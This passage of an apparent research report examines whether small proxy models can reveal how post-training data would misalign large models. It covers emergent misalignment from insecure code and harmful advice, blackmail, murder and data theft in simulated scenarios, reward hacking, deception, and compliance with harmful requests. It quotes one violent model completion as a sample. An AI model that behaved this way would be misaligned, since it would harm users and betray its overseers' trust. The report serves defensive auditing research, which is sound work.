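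Accuracy also depended heavily on the test. Very small models could predict the ranking on ARC Easy, which has simple science questions, but even large proxies did little better than chance on BoolQ, which has yes-or-no questions. A test is predictable when the corpora produce widely spread scores and repeated runs of the same corpus produce similar ones. Changing how the small models are scored can help with both. On two coding tests that were too hard for these models, decision accuracy rose from near chance to about 80% when the researchers replaced pass rates with the probability the models gave to correct answers. The same change did not help on two maths tests.

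*Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model* (2025) found a similar gap between measures when predicting the scores of 13-billion-parameter models after SFT. The average R² was 0.33 when the fit used the accuracy of 1-billion-parameter proxies and 0.85 when it used a measure designed for the purpose.

### Why a small change in learning rate can reverse a ranking

In these experiments, researchers trained every dataset with the same settings at a given model size. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, argue that this apparently fair rule makes the results fragile. They compared DCLM, a widely used web corpus, with a version with more of the repeated text removed, training a 125-million-parameter model on each at two similar, reasonable learning rates. The original corpus did better on both validation loss and benchmarks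 at the lower rate, but the version with less repetition did better on both at the slightly higher rate.

The explanation starts from a single training step. Let ℓ be the training loss, ℓ_val the loss on held-out text, and η the learning rate. A Taylor expansion gives the approximate change in the held-out loss:

Δℓ_val ≈ −η (∇ℓ_val · ∇ℓ) + (η²/2) ∇ℓᵀ H ∇ℓ

The first term measures how well the training data moves the model in the direction that improves held-out predictions. The second depends on H, the curvature of the held-out loss, and measures how much of that gain the model loses by taking too large a step. The second term grows with the square of the learning rate η, so it hardly matters when η is tiny but can determine the ranking when η is larger.

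Suppose that ∇ℓ_val · ∇ℓ is 1.0 for dataset A and 0.8 for dataset B, and that ∇ℓᵀ H ∇ℓ is 8 for A and 2 for B. At η = 0.01, A lowers the loss more than B does (0.0096 versus 0.0079). At η = 0.1, B lowers it more (0.07 versus 0.06). The order changes at η ≈ 0.067. Real training takes many thousands of steps, so this one-step example gives only an intuition for why rankings flip.

Wang and colleagues therefore propose training proxies at a learning rate 10 to 100 times lower than usual. They tested this on 23 data recipes, which varied the mix of sources, the quality filter and the removal of duplicates. For the larger models, they tuned the settings separately for each recipe. The rank correlation between the small and large models was below 0.75 when the proxies were trained at standard learning rates, but a very small learning rate raised it above 0.95 between a 125-million-parameter GPT-2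 and a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, this means that about 90% of recipe pairs were in the right order, up from about 78%. They also proved that a sufficiently small learning rate preserves the ranking in a simplified class of very wide models.

### Why an auditor should keep the original learning rate

Wang and colleagues want to find the dataset that gives the best model after the developer has tuned the training settings for it. An auditor has a different goal, because the target run already used a particular learning rate, which is part of the recipe ψ in the treatment effect. If the two versions of DCLM were an audit's treatment and control, and the developer had used the higher rate, a proxy with a tiny learning rate would probably give the wrong sign.

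Using identical settings in both arms is usually right for an audit, because the auditor usually wants to know what would have happened if the developer had left out the data and changed nothing else. Tuning each arm separately shows what the developer could have achieved without the data, which an auditor may also need to know when judging whether a dataset was worth its side effects.

The best learning rate usually falls as models grow, so keeping the target's learning rate does not always mean copying the number. Developers often have a rule for adjusting settings to model size, which König and colleagues call a scaling recipe. The auditor should apply that rule to the proxy, then repeat the comparison at slightly higher and lower rates. If the sign of the effect changes, the auditor does not yet have a finding to apply to the target. A tiny learning rate may also hide misbehaviour altogether.

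### What pretraining results leave open

An audit of post-training differs from these studies in ways that could make results transfer better or worse. Khaddaj, Magnusson, Wang and their colleagues trained models with at most about 1 billion parameters, far fewer than a frontier model has. Their models started from random parameters and learned to predict text, whereas post-training changes a model that already has many abilities and habits. They measured loss and benchmark scores, which tend to change more smoothly with model size than behaviours such as blackmail do.

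The datasets also differed much more than the two arms of an audit usually do. Replacing Wikipedia with web text changes almost every training example, but an auditor may remove only 3% of an SFT set. Suppose a score varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest value that Magnusson and colleagues report for their largest models. With one run per arm, the difference between the two arms' scores then has a standard deviation of about 2.8 points. The better arm will almost always score higher if the true difference is 10 points, but only about 64% of the time if it is 1 point. With a difference that small, the order could reverse between two model sizes even if size had no effect.

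*The Free-Recipe Limit* (2026) describes this problem in SFT. It compared ways of arranging a fixed amount of data for a 7-billion-parameter model, and the differences were within the noise of a single run. The largest was −0.062, but two repeats of the same comparison gave +0.010 and −0.015. Changing the amount of data had a clearer effect.

### Tests on post-training data

Siboni and Rostami (2026) ran the most thorough test of whether effects carry over in SFT, in *A helps B while B hurts A*. They used a model to turn 110 neuroscience papers into eight types of exercise, including definitions, critiques of methods, and multi-hop questions, which require combining several facts. In each run, they trained a model on 6,000 examples, divided equally among some of the types, and tested it on a type it had not trained on. From many runs, they estimated how much the score on one type changes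 when another type replaces an average one in the training data.

They repeated this on Qwen3 models at five sizes from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The correlations between the effects at the smaller sizes and those at 32 billion ranged from 0.76 to 0.92. The correlation was lowest for the 8-billion-parameter model, even though it was the closest in size to the largest.

Effects kept their sign less often than these correlations might suggest. Of the 21 effects on the three hardest types of exercise, 11 had the same sign at all five sizes and in a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model, while the other 10 changed sign at least once. If signs were random, fewer than one of the 21 effects would be expected to keep the same sign across all six models. Large effects can keep both their sign and most of their magnitude. For example, training on critiques lowered the score on multi-hop questions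 by 9.3 to 11.6 points at every model size, and training on definitions raised it by 4.4 to 5.8. A much smaller shift can change the sign of an effect close to zero, so an auditor should trust the sign of a large effect more than that of a small one.

Siboni and Rostami also used the results from the largest model to choose a better mixture for each of the three hard types, and recorded their choices before training the smaller models on them. The chosen mixture beat an equal mixture of all the other types in 11 of 12 tests. This is good evidence that effects carry over between model sizes, but the predictions went from large to small, and an auditor needs to predict from small to large. On a second set of papers, about cancer treatment, the effects had a correlation of only 0.28 to 0.55 with the original ones. The second set also had fewer training examples and test questions, so the reason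 for the low correlation is unclear. An audit avoids part of this problem because its proxy can use the developer's own data.

Another SFT study found a result close to DataDecide's. *From Instance Selection to Fixed-Pool Data Recipe Search for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) ranked seven methods of selecting training data on a 1.5-billion-parameter model and on a 7-billion-parameter model. Of the 21 pairs of methods, 17 (81%) kept their order. The sizes of the differences were less consistent. One method was about 6 points behind the leader on the small model but only 0.2 points behind on the large one. An auditor who reported the 6-point gap as an estimate for the larger model would have had the order right but greatly overestimated the difference.

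There is less evidence for RL. *Efficient Hyperparameter Optimization for LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared five combinations of training settings on models of 0.5 and 7 billion parameters, and only one of the 10 pairs ranked differently on the two models. The comparison did not vary data or rewards, and it used a single maths test. The paper also found that some high learning rates worked well on the small model but appeared to make the large one overfit.

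### When the sign reverses

Some effects of SFT data change sign in a regular way as models grow. In *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) trained student models of different sizes on either long or short solutions to the same maths problems. In the long solutions, the teacher model reflected on and revised its reasoning. The table gives the average score after training on long solutions minus the average score after training on short ones.

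| Qwen2.5 student | Long minus short, in points |
|---|---|
| 0.5B | −4.7 |
| 1.5B | −7.1 |
| 3B | −3.1 |
| 7B | +1.7 |
| 14B | +4.9 |
| 32B | +13.7 |

Llama students showed the same pattern, with the sign changing between 3 and 8 billion parameters. The largest students were trained with low-rank adapters and the smaller ones with full fine-tuning. This difference might affect the size of the gap for the largest students, but it cannot explain the reversal, because the 3B and 7B students were both trained with full fine-tuning.

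A proxy's abilities may matter more than its parameter count. A 1.5-billion-parameter model specialised in maths had a much smaller gap than a general model of the same size, and Li and colleagues suspect that small general models know too little maths to follow the long solutions. This suggests choosing a proxy by ability as well as size. For an audit of agent behaviour, a recent small model that handles tools well may be a better proxy than an older, larger one that does not.

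The length of training can also affect whether the order holds. In *Capacity-Dependent Effects of Data Selection for Reasoning*, Dang, Just and Jia (2026) had two teacher models solve maths problems, then trained students on either the solutions to which each student assigned the highest probability or those to which it assigned the lowest. After one pass through the data, the high-probability solutions gave better results at nearly every student size. After five passes, they were still generally better for students of 1.5 to 4 billion parameters, but the low-probability solutions gave better results on six of 10 tests for the 7-billion-parameter student and on nine for the 8-billion-parameter one.

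An auditor using a proxy run that was either small or short would therefore have drawn the wrong conclusion about the larger students' full runs. The students differed in model generation as well as size, but Dang and colleagues report similar trends in other model families.

Both studies concern how well a student model learns from difficult solutions, which probably depends on its ability. A simple habit may take less ability to learn, and its effects might carry over more reliably to larger models, but we cannot determine this from maths scores.

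### Extrapolating from several sizes

Suppose that dataset b beats dataset a on a small model. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026) states the condition for dataset a to overtake dataset b as the model grows, which is that b loses more ground to a than its original lead. More runs at the small size give a better estimate of the lead, but estimating how much ground b will lose requires runs at another size.

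The usual remedy is to train proxies at several sizes and look for a trend. Suppose that adding a suspect dataset raises the rate of a behaviour by 12 percentage points in a model of 1 billion parameters, 9 points at 4 billion and 6 points at 16 billion. Each fourfold increase in size reduces the effect by 3 points, so for a model with N billion parameters

effect(N) = 12 − 3 log₄ N

This predicts an effect of 3 points at 64 billion parameters and none at 256 billion. An auditor who assumed that size does not matter would average the three results and predict 9 points at both sizes.

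The effect might shrink to about 71% of its previous value at each step instead of falling in a straight line. This proportional curve also fits, missing the middle result by only half a point, but it never reaches zero.

| Parameters | Measured effect | Constant effect | Same loss at each step | Same proportion at each step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 12 | 9 | 12 | 12 |
| 4B | 9 | 9 | 9 | 8.5 |
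| 16B | 6 | 9 | 6 | 6 |
| 64B | – | 9 | 3 | 4.2 |
| 256B | – | 9 | 0 | 3 |

All three columns show some effect of the data at 64 billion parameters, so a conclusion about its sign is fairly safe there, but the size of the effect varies by a factor of three. At 256 billion, only some of the columns show an effect.

Noise makes the choice harder. If each measured effect has a standard error of 2 points, the 95% interval for the straight-line forecast at 64 billion parameters runs from about −3 to 9. That interval includes zero and barely reaches the constant-effect forecast. As with RL curves, the early part of a trend may not be enough to determine its shape.

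Extrapolation can also miss a reversal. A straight line fitted to the results for Li and colleagues' three smallest Qwen students, against the logarithm of their size, predicts that training on long solutions will lower the 32-billion-parameter student's score by about 3 points, but it raised the score by 13.7 points.

An effect can also grow with model size. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) compared models that saw specialised text, such as text about music, only in fine-tuning with models that had also seen a little of it in pretraining. The early exposure reduced the loss after fine-tuning at every size, and the benefit was largest at 3 billion parameters, the largest size tested. Someone who assumed that the effect stayed constant would have correctly predicted a benefit but underestimated its size. Auditors who made the same mistake about a harmful dataset could approve data that does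 significant harm at full size.

König and colleagues distinguish between assuming that an effect is constant and assuming that it changes predictably. An auditor can test an assumed trend by fitting it to the smaller proxies and predicting the result for the largest one before training that proxy. In the example, the results at 1 and 4 billion parameters correctly predict an effect of 6 points at 16 billion. A failed prediction would rule out the trend, but a successful one supports it only up to the size of the largest proxy, which is much smaller than the target model. To make a claim about the size of an effect, the auditor therefore needs two full-size check runs, one with the suspect data and one without.

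## Misaligned behaviour across model sizes

Besides loss and test scores, auditors usually want to know how a model will behave, such as whether it will deceive its users. A small model might learn to imitate a dataset as well as a large one does but behave quite differently on inputs outside that dataset.

The best evidence comes from emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples leads it to misbehave in unrelated situations. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, including telling users to electrocute themselves. Paulo and colleagues saw the same kind of effect when they trained Olmo 3 7B on bad career advice. Researchers can check whether the effect depends on size by fine-tuning models of different sizes on the same examples.

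### Insecure code in models of 4 to 671 billion parameters

In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) compared the widest range of model sizes. They trained low-rank adapters for 12 open models on 5,400 examples of insecure code. For each model, they also trained a control on secure code, because almost any fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training a little.

The models then completed 240 sentence openings on subjects such as deception, violence and self-preservation, three times each. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the completions from 0 to 10, where 10 is fully aligned. One opening was "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". After training on secure code, DeepSeek-V3.1 continued with "end the friendship". After training on insecure code, it described confronting the person with a gun and making them beg for their life before shooting them.

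The table shows the control's average score minus the treatment's, so a positive number means insecure code made the model worse. The last column counts the seeds with a statistically significant increase in misalignment.

| Model | Parameters | First seed | Second seed | Seeds with misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671B | 3.06 | 4.42 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671B | 1.34 | 2.29 | 1 |
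| Qwen3-235B | 235B | 1.02 | 1.21 | 2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 120B | 0.11 | 0.35 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70B | 0.99 | 2.06 | 1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 70B | 0.33 | −0.37 | 0 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30B | 0.34 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 30B | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 20B | −1.46 | −0.48 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 8B | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8B | 0.07 | – | 0 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 4B | −0.28 | 0.28 | 0 |

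Only two of the 12 models became misaligned with both seeds, and each has more than 200 billion parameters. Schreiber and Goldstein also reproduced the effect in GPT-4o. Across all 13 models, the correlation between size and the strength of the effect was 0.67 (p = 0.012).

### How strong the evidence for a size trend is

Thirteen models is a small sample, and the few largest account for most of the trend. Among the nine models in the table with 120 billion parameters or fewer, the correlation is only about 0.3, which could easily be chance. GPT-4o's place in the ranking depends on an outside estimate of 200 billion parameters, since OpenAI has not published the figure. Schreiber and Goldstein acknowledge that the two largest effects could account for the result, or that it could reflect differences between model families.

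Models of the same size also differed a lot. On average, the effect was twice as large in DeepSeek-V3.1 as in its base version, but at 30 billion parameters, the base version of Qwen3 was affected more than the instruction-tuned one. With only two seeds, adding a third seed could easily change how some of these models are classified.

Schreiber and Goldstein also used a scaling rule to set each model's learning rate, so the models differed in learning rate as well as size. Larger models usually get lower rates, which tend to reduce emergent misalignment. The difference in rates therefore probably doesn't explain why the largest models were affected most, but it could have distorted the trend.

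Comparisons within one model family are more convincing. Schreiber and Goldstein cite work by Chua and colleagues, who trained Qwen3 models on bad medical advice. The 32-billion-parameter model gave misaligned answers about 42% of the time, and the 8-billion-parameter model between 0% and 9%. The same 32-billion-parameter model showed no emergent misalignment when trained on insecure code, so the model size needed to show the effect seems to depend on the data.

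### Other data misaligns small models too

In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner and colleagues had already produced emergent misalignment in very small models by training them on other kinds of harmful advice, about medicine, extreme sports and risky investments. According to *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff et al., 2026), they made these datasets because models trained on insecure code often gave incoherent answers to general questions.

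Schreiber and Goldstein's own medical experiment supports the same conclusion. They trained 12 models on reckless medical advice, and all became significantly misaligned, including the smallest, which had 4 billion parameters. Misalignment still increased with model size, with a correlation of 0.90. A small proxy would therefore have shown that this dataset causes misalignment but underestimated the harm to a large model.

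However, some of the test sentences concern harm and human safety, which is close to what the models learn directly from reckless medical advice. Part of the score may therefore measure how well the models learned the training task rather than how far the misbehaviour spread.

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, avoided this problem by excluding test items from the same domain as the training data. They fine-tuned eight open models of 4 to 70 billion parameters on 13 harmful datasets, with the same learning rate for every model. They measured eight kinds of misbehaviour and expressed each change as a share of the room the model had to get worse:

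Δ = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

For example, a rise from 20% to 40% gives a Δ of 0.25. Averaged over datasets and behaviours, the results were:

| Model | Average Δ |
|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 |

Misaligned behaviour shows no clear relationship with model size. The two Gemma 3 models scored almost the same, although one is three times as large as the other, and the smaller Qwen3 model was affected slightly more than the larger one. Ministral's score may be too high, because the model lost almost 7 points on tests of ability, and a less able model can give bad answers for reasons other than misalignment. Each score comes from only one training run per dataset.

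These results don't contradict Schreiber and Goldstein's as much as they seem to. The largest model Domingues and colleagues tested has 70 billion parameters, so they could not have seen a change above 200 billion. Like Schreiber and Goldstein, they also found that training on insecure code has little effect on smaller models' answers to general questions. The average rate of misaligned answers was zero on the eight questions that researchers most often use to detect emergent misalignment.

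### What an auditor could wrongly conclude from small models

Insecure code had a measured effect of 1.1 points in Qwen3-235B, significant with both seeds, but proxy runs on smaller models would have underestimated it. An auditor who ran treatment and control on Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-30B-Instruct, with two seeds each, would find average effects of 0.00 and 0.27 points, neither of them significant, and would probably conclude that the data is harmless. Extrapolating from these results with a straight line against the logarithm of size would predict an effect of about 0.5 points in Qwen3-235B.

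Schreiber and Goldstein discuss a study by Dickson (2025) of models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, in which larger models tended to be less misaligned. The trend was not statistically significant (p = 0.07), and misalignment was rare at every size. An auditor who extrapolated the trend to a frontier model would still predict even less misalignment, but evidence from models above 200 billion parameters suggests the opposite.

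A small model can also show a change in the wrong direction. *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang, 2026) studies a method that repeatedly trains a model on its own answers. The researchers add a harmless cue, such as the word "Excellent", to a prompt and record the model's answer. They then train the model to give the same answer without the cue, and use the updated model to produce the next answer. They used 20 harmful prompts that the models initially refused or answered safely, yet the share of harmful requests that Qwen3-14B complied with on a separate test rose from 31% to 97%.

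When Abdel Sadek and colleagues repeated this on Qwen3 models of six sizes, the change in compliance grew steadily with size. Compliance rose by about 64 percentage points in the 32-billion-parameter model but fell in the 0.6-billion-parameter model. A developer who tested the method only on the smallest model would have concluded that it made models safer.

The researchers suggest that small models have less room to get worse because they already comply with more harmful requests before the training. They also suggest that larger models respond more strongly to cues in the prompt, which gives the training more to amplify. Training several small models would have helped in this case, because the upward trend was already visible among them. It would not have helped much with insecure code, because the small models showed almost no effect to fit a trend to.

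### Low learning rates and short runs can hide misalignment

Wang and colleagues address unstable data rankings by using a learning rate 10 to 100 times lower than usual, but this could remove the effect that an audit of misbehaviour is meant to detect.

Schreiber and Goldstein found that misalignment from insecure code usually appeared late in training. In each run that became misaligned, they looked for the last saved checkpoint that did not differ significantly from the control. By then, the models had acquired an average of 93% of their eventual skill at writing insecure code. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 reached this level after 8 of about 40 steps with almost no sign of misalignment, but its misalignment then rose sharply. A proxy run that stopped at step 8 would have missed the misalignment.

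OpenAI's fine-tuning service does not provide intermediate checkpoints, so the GPT-4o experiment used a lower learning rate instead, at 3% of the default. This reduction, about 33-fold, is well within the range that Wang and colleagues recommend. Misalignment fell by about three quarters, from 2.38 points to 0.56, while the model kept 97.7% of its performance on the training task. An auditor who checked only whether the model had learned to write insecure code would have had no reason to suspect this drop.

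In a model with a weaker effect, the remainder could be too small to detect. If Qwen3-235B's effect shrank in the same proportion, it would fall from 1.1 points to about 0.26. Schreiber and Goldstein measured an effect of about that size in Qwen3-30B-Instruct and could not distinguish it from zero.

An experiment by Zhang and colleagues may explain why low learning rates have this effect. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice, using several schedules that raised and lowered the learning rate during training. Misalignment mostly increased as the training loss fell, and no schedule produced a much better-aligned model at the same or lower loss. A low rate may therefore reduce misalignment mainly because training ends at a higher loss. A test of coding skill can fail to detect this difference in loss, because a model may already write insecure code reliably while its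 training loss is still falling.

These results are another reason to use the target's learning rate and number of passes through the suspect data in the proxy runs, and to compare treatment and control at several checkpoints. An auditor who also wants to rank datasets by quality can use Wang and colleagues' low learning rate in separate runs.

When misalignment appears also depends on the data. In models trained on reckless medical advice, it emerged after only about 39% of the eventual reduction in training loss. A short run is less likely to miss misalignment that appears this early, but the auditor will not usually know in advance how early to expect it.

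### Lessons that carried over to a larger alignment pipeline

General lessons about training may carry over more reliably than the effect of a particular dataset. de la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, tested three of them in new settings. (A model organism is a model that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so that they can study it.)

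Anthropic's blackmail research found that training examples that give reasons for good behaviour generalise better than examples that only show it. de la Fuente and Conmy tested this on Qwen3-4B with a trivial habit, putting the final answer in a box. After training on boxed answers to maths problems, the model boxed only about 10% of its answers to other questions. When each training response began with a sentence stating that the model always boxes its answers, the figure rose to 94.5%.

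The lesson held in the small model, but perhaps partly for a different reason. Replacing the sentence with one unrelated to boxing still raised the figure to as much as 62.5%, which de la Fuente and Conmy can't explain. A proxy can reproduce a larger model's result through a different cause, so an auditor who wants to explain a behaviour needs controls like this one in the proxy too.

A model can also lose ability when it trains on another model's responses. Qwen3.5-4B's accuracy on the GPQA science questions fell from about 73% to between 57% and 60% after it trained on responses that GPT-4.1 or Claude Sonnet 5 had rewritten. When Qwen3.5-4B rewrote the responses itself, its accuracy after training was 67% to 69%.

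They then looked for the same problem in Model-Spec Midtraining, an alignment method that other researchers had applied to Qwen3-32B. Its SFT data consists of Claude's responses reflecting a philosophy of impermanence, which should make a model less inclined to harm people out of self-interest. Training on this data reduced GPQA accuracy from about 70% to 48%. It also reduced the average rate of murder and data theft in simulated scenarios from over 40% to about 2%.

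Mixing in about 3,000 of Qwen3-32B's own answers to ordinary prompts restored accuracy to 69%, and the misbehaviour rate stayed low, at 4%. Training on the ordinary answers after the alignment data also restored accuracy, but misbehaviour returned to 41%.

This illustrates the third lesson, that later harmless training can erase a behaviour. In a separate test, de la Fuente and Conmy continued training two finished versions of the 32-billion-parameter model on ordinary data. The version trained with SFT alone lost up to 88% of its improvement in behaviour, and the version first trained on documents about the philosophy lost up to 39%. They ran this test with a single seed.

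The result on lost ability is the most useful for audits, because it carried over from a small model to one eight times as large. Both models lost ability, but the small one lost 13 to 17 points and the large one lost 22, and the training data differed as well. Three successes out of three are also weak evidence of how often such lessons carry over, because de la Fuente and Conmy chose lessons they had reason to expect would hold. They acknowledge that none of the results was especially surprising.

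### Fixes that worked on larger models

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes a larger test, in which agents powered by Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to train away 10 problems, including deception, sycophancy and reward hacking, in models of 2 to 7 billion parameters. The agents proposed a training method, ran it for about 30 minutes on one GPU, saw the scores and tried again. For each problem, the researchers then applied a leading method to a model 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

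All 10 methods still improved the larger model's score on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The researchers had used that benchmark to choose among the leading methods, which might have favoured ones that happened to suit it. They also ran conversations, not used for selection, in which another model tried to provoke the misbehaviour. In these conversations, the larger models generally behaved better with the fix than without it.

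This is encouraging for developers who want to test a remedy cheaply, but it is weaker evidence for audits. The agents tried roughly 150 methods per problem, so the winners probably had large effects, which are the least likely to change sign between sizes. Most of the methods also had the model generate its own training data, so the larger model trained on different examples from the smaller one. A procedure for improving behaviour carried over, but an auditor needs to know whether a fixed set of examples has the same effect at both sizes.

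The range of model sizes is also limited. Chen and colleagues worked with a much larger model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, but an agent searched for training data directly on that model. Nobody has yet shown that a fix found on a 2-billion-parameter model works on a frontier model.

Another of their experiments suggests that a narrow test can be a bigger obstacle than a small model. When the agents worked to improve a model's score on a single benchmark for prompt injection (hidden instructions in the material a model is processing), their best method closed 71% of the gap to a perfect score. The same method closed 2% of the gap on a second prompt injection benchmark and made the model worse on a third.

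### How to read a positive and a negative result

How much an auditor can learn from a proxy depends on how often it would show an effect that exists in the target. Let p be the auditor's initial probability that the data misaligns the target, s the probability that the proxy shows an effect if it does, and f the probability that the proxy shows one if it does not. After a negative result, Bayes' theorem gives

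P(data misaligns target | no effect in proxy) = p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

In Schreiber and Goldstein's insecure-code experiments, 2 of the 17 runs on models with 120 billion parameters or fewer showed significant misalignment. This suggests that s is about 0.12 when the target is a large model that the data does misalign. If p is 50% and f is 5%, a negative result lowers the probability that the data misaligns the target only to 48%. With data like the medical advice, which affected every model, s might be 0.95, and the same result would lower that probability to 5%.

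When s is low, a positive result is more informative than a negative one. A positive result raises the probability that the target is misaligned from 50% to about 71% if s is 0.12, and to 95% if s is 0.95. But these figures assume that false alarms occur only by chance. The small model may really become misaligned when the target does not, which makes f higher. In Domingues and colleagues' experiments, Gemma-3-4B was almost three times as susceptible as the newer Gemma-4-31B, and Qwen3-8B was clearly affected while the newer Qwen3.8-27B was not.

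A positive result in a fair comparison shows that the data can cause the behaviour, which is a good reason to remove the data or pay for a full-size run to check. It does not show how large the effect would be in the target model. After a negative result, the auditor should not clear the data without separate evidence that the proxy would have shown the problem.

### Checking that the proxy can show the behaviour

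Before training, the auditor should check that the proxy's score on the test has room to rise or fall. Chen and colleagues used only benchmarks on which the untrained model scored between 5% and 90%, to exclude tests that might be beyond its abilities or that left too little to improve. They also read about 25 responses to each benchmark to check that it elicited the intended behaviour and that the model had not misunderstood the task. An auditor who looked only at scores would miss the problem DeepMind found with Olmo 3, which seldom noticed the opportunity for blackmail.

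The auditor can train the proxy on data already known to cause similar misbehaviour. If the behaviour does not appear, a negative result with the suspect data is weak evidence that the data is harmless. The known data should resemble the suspect data as closely as possible. Qwen3-4B, for example, would pass this check with reckless medical advice, yet it showed no effect when trained on the insecure code that misaligned Qwen3-235B.

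The training method can also prevent the behaviour from appearing. Qwen3.8-27B's near-perfect score in Domingues and colleagues' table may be an example. Most of its layers combine information across tokens using a mechanism other than ordinary attention, and the adapters did not modify that mechanism. The adapters still fit the training data, so the training loss would not have revealed the problem. This is another reason to repeat one comparison with full fine-tuning.

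Mixing the suspect data with other data can also hide an effect. *Activation Oracles* (2025) used six models of 8 or 9 billion parameters, each fine-tuned on an equal mixture of harmful advice and ordinary chat. Only one, a Qwen3-8B model trained on risky financial advice, became clearly misaligned, at a rate of 18%. Rosser and Lee measured a similar rate of 18.7% in Olmo 3 7B with a similar mixture, so the chat data does not always suppress the effect. Clarke and colleagues found that clean data can also strengthen a hidden behaviour, so an auditor should train the proxy on the suspect data both alone and in a realistic mixture.

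The choice of test also matters, because a single test can miss a change in behaviour. In Domingues and colleagues' experiments, models trained on insecure code had a misalignment rate of zero on the eight standard questions, but they had become more discriminatory on a test of discrimination. Using several tests makes it less likely that an auditor will miss such a change.

All the models in a comparison should go through these tests in the same session, with the same grader. De la Fuente and Conmy found a difference of 8.3 percentage points between two versions of a model when they tested them in separate sessions. The difference shrank to 0.2 points when they tested both in the same session.

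## How many runs and how much compute an audit needs

The cost of an audit depends mainly on how small an effect it has to detect, because detecting a smaller effect takes more repeated runs. The budget has these parts:

cost = arms × seeds × (proxy run + its evaluation) + check runs × (full-size run + its evaluation)

Suppose a developer used SFT on 10 billion tokens to train a model with 100 billion parameters, and the model blackmails in 20% of trials. The auditor suspects five parts of the SFT data and plans six arms. Five treatments each leave out one suspect part, and the control leaves out an equally large random sample. The auditor wants to know whether removing any one of these parts would lower the rate to 14%.

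### How many seeds each arm needs

Two kinds of noise affect the measured rate. Training again with another seed produces a slightly different model, and a limited number of test prompts gives only an estimate of how often that model misbehaves. If σ is the standard deviation between seeds and m is the number of test prompts, the variance of one run's measured rate p is

V = σ² + p(1 − p)/m

The example assumes that σ is 3 percentage points and that the auditor tests every model on 500 prompts. Using 500 prompts adds sampling noise with a standard deviation of about 1.8 points at a rate of 20% and 1.6 points at 14%. Adding the variances from seed noise and sampling noise gives a V of 12.2 squared percentage points for the control and 11.4 for the treatment. Seed noise differs between behaviours and recipes, so a real audit should begin by training the control with several seeds to estimate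 σ.

To detect a difference of δ, each arm needs

n = (z_α + z_β)² × (V_control + V_treatment) / δ²

seeds. The value of z_α sets the false-alarm rate and is 1.96 for the usual 5%. The value of z_β sets the power, which is the chance of detecting an effect of size δ if there is one, and it is 0.84 for a power of 80%. For a fall from 20% to 14%,

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 23.6 / 6² ≈ 5.1

so the auditor needs 6 seeds per arm. Five treatments give five chances of a false alarm, however. The simplest correction divides the 5% equally among the five comparisons, which raises z_α to 2.58 and n to 8. Six arms with 8 seeds each make 48 runs.

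| Fall in the blackmail rate | Seeds per arm, one comparison | Seeds per arm, five comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 20% to 14% | 6 | 8 |
| 20% to 16% | 12 | 18 |
| 20% to 18% | 48 | 71 |

The difference δ is squared in the formula, so detecting an effect a third as large takes about nine times as many seeds. With six arms, detecting the 2-point fall would take 426 runs.

These numbers are slightly too low because the formula treats σ as known. An auditor who estimates σ from only the two arms being compared needs 7 seeds per arm for one comparison and 10 for five comparisons. Estimating σ from all six arms together removes most of this increase.

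Adding test prompts helps only up to a point. With 100 prompts, detecting the 6-point fall would take 11 seeds per arm instead of 6, and even an unlimited number of prompts would only reduce the 6 seeds to 4. Giving the control more runs than each treatment also helps a little, because all five treatments are compared with the same control. Splitting the 48 runs into 13 for the control and 7 for each treatment, instead of 8 for every arm, reduces the variance of each comparison by about 12%.

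Varying only the post-training seed also leaves out some of the variation between models. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) attributed 19% of the variance in how often jailbreaks worked to the post-training seed, 32% to the pretraining run and 49% to the pretraining data.

### Operations, GPU-hours and money

The compute for a run depends on the number of tokens, D, and the number of active parameters, N. Active parameters are those the model uses for each token. In a mixture-of-experts model, N is much smaller than its total number of parameters. For example, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes a model that has 501 billion parameters but uses only 23.4 billion for each token.

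Running a model with N active parameters takes about one multiplication and one addition per active parameter for each token, so generating D tokens takes about 2ND operations. *Beyond Repeated Sampling* (2026) gives this as the standard estimate. Training also requires computing gradients, which takes about another 4ND operations, for a total of about 6ND. If training goes through the data more than once, D includes the tokens from every pass. Both formulas leave out the operations that compare tokens with one another. These made up about 2% of the total in Beam's pretraining, but their share grows with the length of the text.

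In the example, the original SFT run took

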